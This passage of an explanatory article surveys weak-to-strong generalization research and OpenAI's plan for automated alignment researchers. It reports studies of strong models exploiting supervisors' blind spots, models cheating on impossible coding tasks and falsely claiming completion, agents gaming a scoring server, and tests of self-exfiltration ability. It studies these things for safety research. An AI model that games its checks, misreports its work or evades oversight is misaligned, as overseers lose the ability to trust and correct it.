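In preliminary trials, the method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues explained that wide gaps in those settings were no harder to cross than narrow ones, but this explanation seems incomplete. If every step recovered 10% of the distance to the next ceiling, three steps would still get further than one, because each new supervisor would be slightly better than the last. The intermediate students were probably worse teachers than their accuracy suggested, perhaps because they passed on mistakes learned from the previous model.

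Later work on chess puzzles supports this suspicion. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest model solved 38.1% of puzzles when it learned directly from the smallest and 39.1% at the end of a plain chain. The chain could add little, because the same model solved only 40% after training on correct moves. Direct training had already recovered about 94% of the gap, although the supervisor's own accuracy was just 6.9%. OpenAI's smallest chess supervisors, by contrast, gave a PGR near zero. One likely reason for the difference is that the 14-billion-parameter model scored zero before fine-tuning, so even bad labels could teach it what form an answer should take. In another family of models, whose smallest member was better at chess, the same calculation gives a PGR of only 38%.

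The chain worked much better once Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed doubtful labels at each step. They trained a small extra network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its chosen move was right, and kept only the moves with the highest estimates. In the first step, about 95% of the moves they kept were correct. With this filter, the chain's last student solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 40% when trained on the same number of correct moves.

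A student can beat its own ceiling in this way because the filter also changes which puzzles the student trains on. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, and a chess engine rated some of the moves it kept as stronger than the official solutions. Most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. In a single step without the chain, training on the filtered labels brought the largest student to 44.1%, and replacing those labels with the official solutions to the same puzzles lowered this only to 43.6%.

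The extra network needs correct labels to learn from, which is the obstacle for superalignment. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had plenty of solved puzzles to train it on. They found that it could handle a new dataset for the same kind of task, such as harder mathematics problems, but did worse on other kinds of task. For superalignment, people would have to train it on problems they can check and hope that it also works on problems they can't.

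### The confidence loss

The most successful method on the language tasks lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In plain fine-tuning, every weak label pulls the student toward the supervisor's answer, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, known as the confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own predictions. Its effect is to replace the weak label with a mixture:

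training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own hardened prediction

The number α sets how much weight the student's own prediction gets. Hardening converts the student's probability to either 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

Suppose the weak supervisor gives an answer a 0.4 probability of being correct, leaning toward no, while the student gives it 0.8, which hardens to 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The confidence loss therefore pushes the student slightly upward from 0.8, whereas plain fine-tuning would have pulled it down toward 0.4 and reversed its answer.

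The same rule can do harm, as the last row of this table of invented cases shows. If the correct answer in that row is yes, the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, but the target still favors the student's answer.

| Weak label | Student's prediction | Hardened | Target with α = 0.5 | Target with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
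| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target probability to the other side of 0.5 from the student's own answer. The supervisor can then only make the student more or less sure of that answer on any one example. Burns and colleagues used a final α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student had to learn the task from the weak labels before α got that high. To give it time, they started α at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training.

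Relying this heavily on the student's own answers could also lead it to give the same answer to everything. To guard against this, the researchers adjusted the cutoff for hardening so that exactly half of the examples in each batch came out as yes, which they could do because they knew that yes and no were equally common in their data. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped a great deal in a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it would not suit open-ended tasks such as writing code.

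For the widest gap, between the smallest supervisor and GPT-4, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the entire performance gap. According to OpenAI's post about the paper, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

The gains depended on a student much stronger than its supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, which makes sense if their own predictions were not much better than the supervisor's labels. The confidence loss also failed to help on some datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers. EleutherAI, whose student was far smaller than GPT-4, found that the method beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but by too little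 to rule out chance. OpenAI's results for models of about that size had also shown little effect.

The method's most important failure was in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's post that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Le and colleagues also found little benefit on public preference data, where it beat plain fine-tuning in only 6 of 12 comparisons. A student's confidence is a good guide only if its initial predictions on the task are sound, and a model trained only to predict text may not reliably identify which chat response people would prefer.

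### Generative fine-tuning

The third method is meant to give the student such an impression before it sees any labels. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations in the reward-modeling data, as it had earlier been trained to predict internet text. They ignored the ratings and included the responses that raters had ranked worst, so the student did not directly learn which responses people preferred. They then fine-tuned it on the weak labels. Earlier research had found that a model trained to predict online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive, and Burns and colleagues hoped for a similar effect with chat responses.

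The extra step also improved models trained on correct labels, so for a fair comparison the ceiling had to be measured again with that step included. Against this higher ceiling, PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It rose further, to between 30% and 40%, when the researchers stopped training when the student was most accurate. They called this cheating because finding that moment requires the correct answers. The result shows what a better stopping rule might achieve, and it brings reward modeling close to the results of plain fine-tuning in the other two settings.

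Even the smaller gain may be somewhat overstated. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student was given work better than its weak supervisor could have produced. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested repeating the test with responses only from weaker models.

Other evidence also suggested that a student can learn more from weak labels than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on a model with no fine-tuning and 78% on one already fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity. A method that could find them there without correct labels might beat plain fine-tuning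 on weak labels.

The researchers tried many simpler ideas, including limiting how far the student could change, averaging its parameters during training, adding random noise to the labels, and training it to give the same answer when a question was reworded. None of these brought a consistent improvement. Keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

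### What the team concluded

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. No single method worked in all three settings. They thought they had shown that a strong model can perform much better than its weak supervisor, and that simple changes can improve the result considerably. They therefore believed researchers could make progress on superalignment by experiment before any superhuman system existed.

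Burns and colleagues also concluded in the 2023 paper that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". When they presented the work at a machine learning conference in July 2024, they changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better. The experiments show that a strong reward model trained on a weak model's preferences can stay close to the weak model's level. Whether the same holds when people supervise superhuman systems depends on how similar the two situations are, and on what happens when an assistant is trained against such a reward model, which the team had not tried.

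The 2024 version also listed poor performance in reward modeling, "even with our best methods", as an important limitation. This was a serious gap because the team hoped to build a superhuman reward model from weak human supervision, which it could then use to align other superhuman systems.

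## How far the weak-to-strong analogy holds

The weak-to-strong experiments are relevant to superalignment only if large models learn from people roughly as they learn from small models. Whether they do depends on why a student outperforms its supervisor. With unlimited data and enough capacity to fit every weak label, the student would copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. Real students don't copy their supervisors exactly, for reasons that may not apply when the supervisor is a person.

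### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues found that students start copying their supervisors early in training. In reward modeling, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had gone through the data. Models often get worse on new examples after seeing the same training examples many times, because they memorize them. These students saw each example only once, and their accuracy fell because they were learning to imitate the supervisor.

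The same happened on the language tasks, where stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. Choosing the moment with the weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. The confidence loss reduced the problem substantially.

Another sign of copying is high agreement between the student and its supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and its student gives the same answer on 80, at most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so at least 10 must be wrong. In all three settings, plain fine-tuning produced students that agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

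Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. EleutherAI suggested that students resist copying because pretraining strongly biases them toward correct answers. Imitating the supervisor would fit the weak labels better, since it accounts for the wrong labels as well as the right ones, but a limited amount of data may not overcome that bias.

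### Random and predictable mistakes

As the film-review example showed, a student can learn its supervisor's mistakes only if they follow a pattern, so two equally accurate sets of labels can have very different effects. Suppose a supervisor gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no science questions right. If the 200 mistakes are random, the student could approach 100% accuracy. If the supervisor instead gets every chemistry question wrong and all the others right, the student can match every label by learning to give the wrong answer to chemistry questions, and its accuracy would stay at 80%.

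Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Each supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. They also added random errors to one limited supervisor's labels. The student roughly matched that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had shed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

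In the most extreme test, the researchers put the weak label in the prompt by ending each question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion of whether the answer was correct and asked what the student thought. The student could then match every label by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which still helped noticeably on several tasks.

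This is bad news for the analogy, because the human mistakes that worried Leike follow patterns that a capable model could learn.

### The two mismatches OpenAI conceded

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways in which their experiments might be easier than the real problem.

One difference from the experiments is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human writing as current models do. They could easily learn to give whatever answer a human rater would give. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models, so their supervisors' mistakes may have been unusually hard to copy. This also makes it less encouraging that larger students copied fewer mistakes, because a larger model is probably better at predicting people's mistakes even if it is no better at predicting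 a small model's.

The other mismatch, which "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls pretraining leakage, is that the students had probably already been trained on human answers to similar questions. The text used to train the GPT-4 series very likely contained simple science questions like those in one of the test datasets. Weak labels could then bring out abilities the student had already learned from human examples. No text contains examples of superhuman work, so a superhuman model would have to acquire such abilities in some other way, and weak labels might not bring them out as easily.

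Another of the team's results fits this concern. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct answers. The models' knowledge of these tasks was evidently fairly easy to bring out.

The image experiment with AlexNet was a partial answer. The students' original training used no labels, so it could not have taught them the classification task through human answers. A second, smaller student scored 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, which gives a PGR of about 58%. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that people never demonstrated in a model's original training data. But naming the object in a photograph is easy for people, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can bring out abilities that people lack.

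### What disagreement can guarantee

The mathematical work gives a more precise account of when a student improves on its labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. They measured error as the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the truth, and disagreement as the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and those of the supervisor. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

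student error ≤ weak error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the trained student still disagrees with it by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the student copies the supervisor perfectly, their disagreement is zero and the bound is 0.20. The student's actual error is also 0.20, because the two models make identical predictions.

The proof is geometric. It treats each possible set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The student can reach only some of these points. The proof assumes that the truth is one of them, a condition known as realizability. It also assumes convexity, meaning that if the student can reach two points, it can reach every point on the straight line between them. Convexity holds, for example, when fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer of a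 network.

Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. The student, the supervisor and the truth then form a triangle whose angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. Convexity means the student could take that step, so it would not have been at the closest point. Because the angle is at least 90 degrees, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. The weak supervisor's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the disagreement between the two.

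The student improves because it can't represent part of the supervisor's error, but it keeps the part it can represent. The bound therefore agrees with the experiments on predictable mistakes, and a very flexible student may gain little this way.

On artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement over its supervisor almost exactly matched the disagreement between them. On a dataset of molecules, they compared students trained by eight supervisors, and the student with the lowest value of weak error minus disagreement also had the lowest true error. The true errors were all somewhat above the simple bound, though. For the best student, the bound was about 0.90 and the true error was 1.07. A second theorem allows for this by adding error terms when the student can't represent the truth exactly or sees only a limited number of labels.

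Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so the bound could in principle show how much a student had improved on a task that nobody can grade. But it is hard to confirm that the student is capable of learning the truth. When Charikar and colleagues had a better model supervise a worse one, the disagreement matched the accuracy that the student lost. Disagreement alone therefore could not show whether a student had gained or lost accuracy.

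Later papers extended this work to tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, which is closer to what Burns and colleagues studied. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for the usual training objective in classification. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a looser result that does not require the truth to be within reach:

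weak error − C√disagreement ≤ student error ≤ weak error + C√disagreement

Here C is a positive constant. If C is 1, the weak error is 0.50, and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Disagreement then only limits how far the student's error can be above or below its supervisor's. They also pointed out that training works by reducing disagreement, which reduces the room for improvement.

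### Correcting labels and reaching new cases

People supervising a superhuman system would misjudge some cases and be unable to judge others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats these as two separate problems. A student model can correct wrong labels, and it can also extend what it has learned to unlabeled cases.

Their example uses two crude rules to label reviews. A review containing "incredible" is labeled positive, one containing "horrible" is labeled negative, and the rest get no label. Suppose one review calls a film "an incredible waste of time" and another calls it "a horrible waste of time". The rules label the first positive and the second negative. A student that recognizes the two as nearly the same can't easily fit both labels. If most labels on similar reviews are right, it will do better overall by calling both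 negative, which corrects the first label. It will probably also call "a dull waste of time" negative, although neither rule applies to that review.

A student that only counts words doesn't get this benefit, because it can fit the labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It then repeats all of the labels' mistakes and has to guess about reviews that contain neither word. When the student instead used a pretrained model's representation of each review, it improved on the rules where they applied and did reasonably well where they didn't.

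Lang and colleagues turned this intuition into error bounds, which require that wrongly labeled and unlabeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. They also showed how to check the first condition on a sample of data, and found some evidence that it holds in practice.

For a superhuman system, the corresponding requirement is that work people can't judge resembles work they can, in the ways that affect how the model generalizes. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess, training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles and testing them on puzzles with a difficulty rating of 2,000 or higher. The models did about as well on these hard puzzles as before the training, or slightly worse. They did improve on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On the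 language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty, but the chess results give little reason to expect such training to help with the hardest problems.

### What the student must already know

Both theories depend on the student having good representations before it sees any weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of two language models saved at different stages of their original training, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each copy became a student that learned from a smaller model which of two responses was more harmless or more helpful.

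Students from the earliest stages, including roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Students from later stages overtook their supervisors, and the improvement then leveled off. The students' performance correlated closely with how easily a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity. This is partly expected, since the students themselves were simple classifiers on top of a frozen model. Even so, the results support Burns and colleagues' view that weak labels mainly bring out what the student has already learned.

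Yao and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of learning, that a student starting from random settings can fail to learn a hard concept even from correct labels. Pretraining helps by starting the student close enough to the right answer that training on weak labels moves it closer, although the supervisor's consistent errors limit how close it can get.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), from the same month, explains how weak labels might pick out the right piece of knowledge. It studies a small network whose pretraining had narrowed down where a useful feature lay without identifying it exactly. Suppose inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the feature down to 100 of them. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the network needs about 100^1.5 = 1,000 weakly labeled examples to find the feature, regardless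 of the other 9,900 dimensions. The network also kept most of what it had learned about other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning could erase related features.

The proof assumes a supervisor that is already nearly right, and the supervisor's errors help set a limit on how accurately the student can locate the feature. The proof is therefore a better explanation of how weak labels can efficiently draw out existing knowledge than of how a student could surpass its supervisor on the same task. It covers only two-layer networks, and the experiments used artificial data.

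Pretraining leakage is still a problem. The Pythia and OLMo students judged helpfulness and harmlessness, which people discuss at length in the kind of text used for pretraining. Pretraining could have made these concepts easy to find, but it may not do the same for something no person understands, such as a subtle danger in a superhuman system's plan.

### Results outside OpenAI's experiments

The basic effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. In EleutherAI's replication, a small Qwen model from Alibaba supervised a Llama model from Meta, so the effect did not depend on the two belonging to the same family. EleutherAI also tried to improve on plain fine-tuning, but none of its changes helped consistently. It had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, tried two other training objectives, and used classifiers on the student's internal activity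 to replace labels or discard the most doubtful ones. EleutherAI suggested that plain fine-tuning might already be bringing out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks, but warned that larger models might behave differently.

The effect also depends on whether the supervisor learned from the same mix of cases that it later labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may partly learn to recognize the background. It then tends to mislabel the minority of photographs that show cows in deserts.

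In their mathematical model, given enough weak labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor if the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments on several image datasets supported the theory.

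Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using an objective that tolerates some wrong labels. This improved results across ten pairs of models when the shares were far apart, without needing to know which examples belonged to the minority. Still, the underlying difficulty would be hard to avoid in superalignment. Human experts learn from human work, but they would have to judge a superhuman system's work, which would have a very different mix of features. Le and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in tests on preference data, where the students' gains often shrank on data from other sources.

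Copying can also weaken abilities the student already has. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student to match, word by word, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Before training, the student solved 56.7% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the teacher solved 51.3%. After training, the student solved about 50%, slightly less than its teacher.

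They did better by transferring only what the teacher had gained from reinforcement learning. For each possible next word, they compared the teacher's probability before and after that training. If the probability had doubled from 10% to 20%, the student received a positive reward for the word, and if it had halved from 40% to 20%, the student received an equally large negative one. This left out many of the preferences the teacher had only because it was small. The student rose to 63.1%, and another that started at 72.5% reached 77.6%.

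Here a weaker model clearly improved a stronger one. But the teacher had learned from problems whose answers a program could check, so the signal it passed on came from reliable feedback. The result shows that a teacher with limited ability can still pass on a good signal. It doesn't show what happens when the feedback contains human misjudgments.

### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

An average score like PGR doesn't show where a student's remaining mistakes are. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) tested whether those mistakes are concentrated where the supervisor couldn't notice them. The students learned from a weaker model to prefer harmless responses, while a second objective pulled them in another direction. In one version, training pushed the student further toward a harmful response whenever it already favored one. A more realistic version also trained the student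 on examples of helpful responses, since helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict.

The researchers then looked at the questions that the student answered correctly without the conflict and incorrectly with it. The "deception score" is the fraction of these questions that the strong model "knew" and the weak one didn't, where "knew" means giving the right answer a probability of at least 75% after training on correct labels.

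In reward modeling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, some were above 0.5, and they rose as the gap between the two models widened. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained the models to produce preferred responses directly. Passing the labels through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat, but using only the supervisor's correct and confident labels did not lower them.

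Yang and colleagues suggested that strong models can detect gaps in their supervisors' knowledge and exploit them. A simpler explanation is that a competing objective would win first where the supervisor is unsure or wrong, because the labels there push the student only weakly toward the right answer or push it the wrong way. This would happen even if the student could not detect the gaps. It would also explain why keeping only the confident labels failed, since doing so adds no supervision where the supervisor lacks knowledge. The researchers did find that the scores grew faster than the share of cases where only the strong model had the relevant knowledge, but this could happen without deception if the labels on those cases were the weakest.

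The researchers were more cautious about students trained without a conflict. Among these, too, stronger students made more mistakes of this kind, but the researchers said they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

The pattern matters even if no model intended to deceive anyone. A supervisor that checked only the cases it understood would see few of these mistakes and overestimate the student's safety. Commercial assistants also have to balance several goals, so the conflict in the experiment is realistic.

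### Putting people in the supervisor's place

These studies used small models, fixed rules or artificial labels in place of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed checking the analogy by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results were similar. Researchers could grade the results because adults know the answers. The trial would address the imitation mismatch fairly well. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people reason and make mistakes, so it might predict a child's mistakes much better than a small model's. The trial would not address pretraining leakage, because the training text would also include the adults' answers.

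With a superhuman system, no more capable supervisor would be available to grade the result. Even if the model generalized as its developers hoped, they would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it. EleutherAI also found that the gains varied greatly between datasets, and concluded that weak-to-strong generalization could not solve the supervision problem on its own.

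## The plan to have AI systems do the alignment research

OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it solve most of the problem of aligning a superintelligence. It didn't expect people to solve that problem by themselves. The weak-to-strong experiments tested one possible way to align the first such researcher.

### From the first AI researcher to superintelligence

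Burns and colleagues set out the plan's steps in an appendix to their paper. The plan starts once a model is capable enough to automate machine learning research, and alignment research in particular. The developers align this model with the best methods they have by then, such as RLHF, scalable oversight or training on weak labels. It has to be aligned well enough to do research safely and productively, which is a lower standard than aligning a superintelligence for every use.

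The developers then validate the result by red-teaming the model, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior, and by studying it with interpretability methods. The July 2023 announcement also proposed testing the whole procedure by training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the researchers' methods detect the problem. For example, one group could train a model to hide security holes in certain kinds of code, then give it to a second group that doesn't know about the flaw. If the second group's checks miss it, they aren't reliable enough to clear a real model. Finding the flaw is weaker evidence that the checks work, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

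In the last step, the developers use a large amount of compute to run the automated researcher, which looks for ways to align much smarter systems. Leike told Filan that automated researchers are easier to recruit than human ones because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. These researchers would first try to align the next version of themselves. Later versions might look for something very different from today's methods, such as a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees.

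### What the AI researcher would take over

Leike pictured handing over one kind of task at a time to AI systems, while people concentrated on the rest. He wanted AI systems to eventually do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. The last few percent make a large difference because the work left to people would limit the pace. If people do a tenth of the work, a team can do at most ten times as much as before, however fast the AI works, and if they do a hundredth, the limit rises to 100 times.

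Leike divided alignment research tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results, which he expected the AI industry to automate anyway. The second was deciding what to do, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what should follow a paper the team had just finished. He saw automating this second group as his team's real job because experts disagreed so much about which directions were promising.

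Filan suggested to Leike that such a system might itself be dangerous, because it would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Leike thought this depended on which skills models acquired first, and that researchers could measure this. They could test how well a model can lie consistently, or break through security and copy itself out of the company, and compare this with how much it helps with research.

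Leike also argued that the AI researcher wouldn't need long-term goals. It could do many small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, and people could combine the results. When Filan objected that choosing a good next experiment requires knowing the wider aim, Leike replied that the instructions could describe it. In training, a person would reward suggestions that looked better than their own ideas, without waiting years to see whether they worked. A system trained this way might be less capable, but Leike could accept that because the system only had to be useful to OpenAI and wouldn't have to compete in the market.

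This makes the system safer in one respect but brings back the weakness of human feedback, because the reward depends on a person's first impression of a research direction.

### AI critics and automated interpretability

Part of the team worked on making such judgments more reliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the scalable oversight group trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

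It was hard to reward the critic for finding real mistakes rather than for sounding convincing, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The rest of the training was standard RLHF.

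Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching the critic by using a larger model instead of this training would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

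The critic also helped outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless" and had people recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The comparison overstates the critic's effect on reviewers because the critic had also selected the answers they rechecked, though that selection is useful too.

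CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code, and they didn't train a new assistant on the improved ratings, so they couldn't say whether better criticism led to a better model. The method depends on contractors who understand the work well enough to plant a bug and explain it, so it would be hard to use on research that nobody fully understands.

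For validation, OpenAI also hoped to automate interpretability. In May 2023, two months before the announcement, its researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL responded to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the prediction matched the actual activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The method could cover far more neurons than people could study by hand, but most of its explanations were poor.

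### Checking the automated researcher's work

The main objection to the plan is that it is circular. People would use an AI researcher because they don't know how to align systems smarter than themselves, but they would need to know that its research was sound before acting on it. Filan asked what problems a well-aligned AI researcher would solve that people hadn't already solved in building it. Leike answered that plenty of problems would remain, because a superintelligence would be much faster and more general, and would require much greater confidence.

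Leike's reply on checking was that evaluating research is easier than doing it, but how far this goes depends on the research.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones, a distinction they credit to Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success, while fuzzy tasks have none, and experts may reasonably disagree about the results. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, but the danger comes from those on which human judgment is regularly wrong.

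Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research has many tasks of this dangerous kind. Developers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful system. Scientists in other fields have made bad judgments too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. But in alignment, a mistaken judgment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

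The argument holds even if the AI doing the research isn't plotting anything. Training it on human approval would again leave in the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might store a test for hidden goals in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. It could also produce so many papers that reviewers have to rush.

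Even if each paper is sound on its own, combining them creates another problem, because they may share the same errors. Suppose a company has ten studies, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly clear it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on a theory of how models behave that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten fail if it is. Then the chance is at least 10%. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same weights and training.

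Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. People can still catch most of these errors easily. Having a second AI system check the work may not be enough, though. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

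Leike's reply is convincing for crisp research but only partly convincing for fuzzy research. A reviewer who catches half the errors can make a research team much more productive. Deciding that the next model is safe is harder, because the reviewer has to be confident that no serious error remains. Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train the AI on tasks people can check and hope that the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight. Both were already on the Superalignment team's agenda, so the plan would need substantial progress on its own research problems before people could trust the automated researcher with the fuzzy ones.

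### Anthropic's April 2026 test

By 2026, researchers could try out parts of the plan. Wen and colleagues, including Leike and another former member of the Superalignment team, had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision itself. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that returned a PGR score for each submission. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

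The agents took five days to raise the PGR from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97. The 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents did best when each began from a different, vaguely worded direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse with a fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it worked.

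The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. The two researchers who set the baseline tuned four old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited submissions let the agents use test scores to guide their search, which tends to inflate the best score. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, but they detected and disqualified the entries.

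Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic called it the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up, the method had scored 0.78, well below the best.

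The way this method works helps explain the failure. It treats the weak teacher as an unreliable witness and corrects its labels using the student's own first impression. Suppose the student initially thinks there is a 70% chance that response A is better. The teacher chooses B, and the method estimates that the teacher is right in 60% of such cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

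0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the corrected label still favors A. If the student had no initial opinion and began at 50%, the result would be 40%, and the label would simply follow the teacher. On the production data, the student's first impressions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspected that a better way of asking the student for its opinion might have helped, but they had tried only a simple one.

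### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

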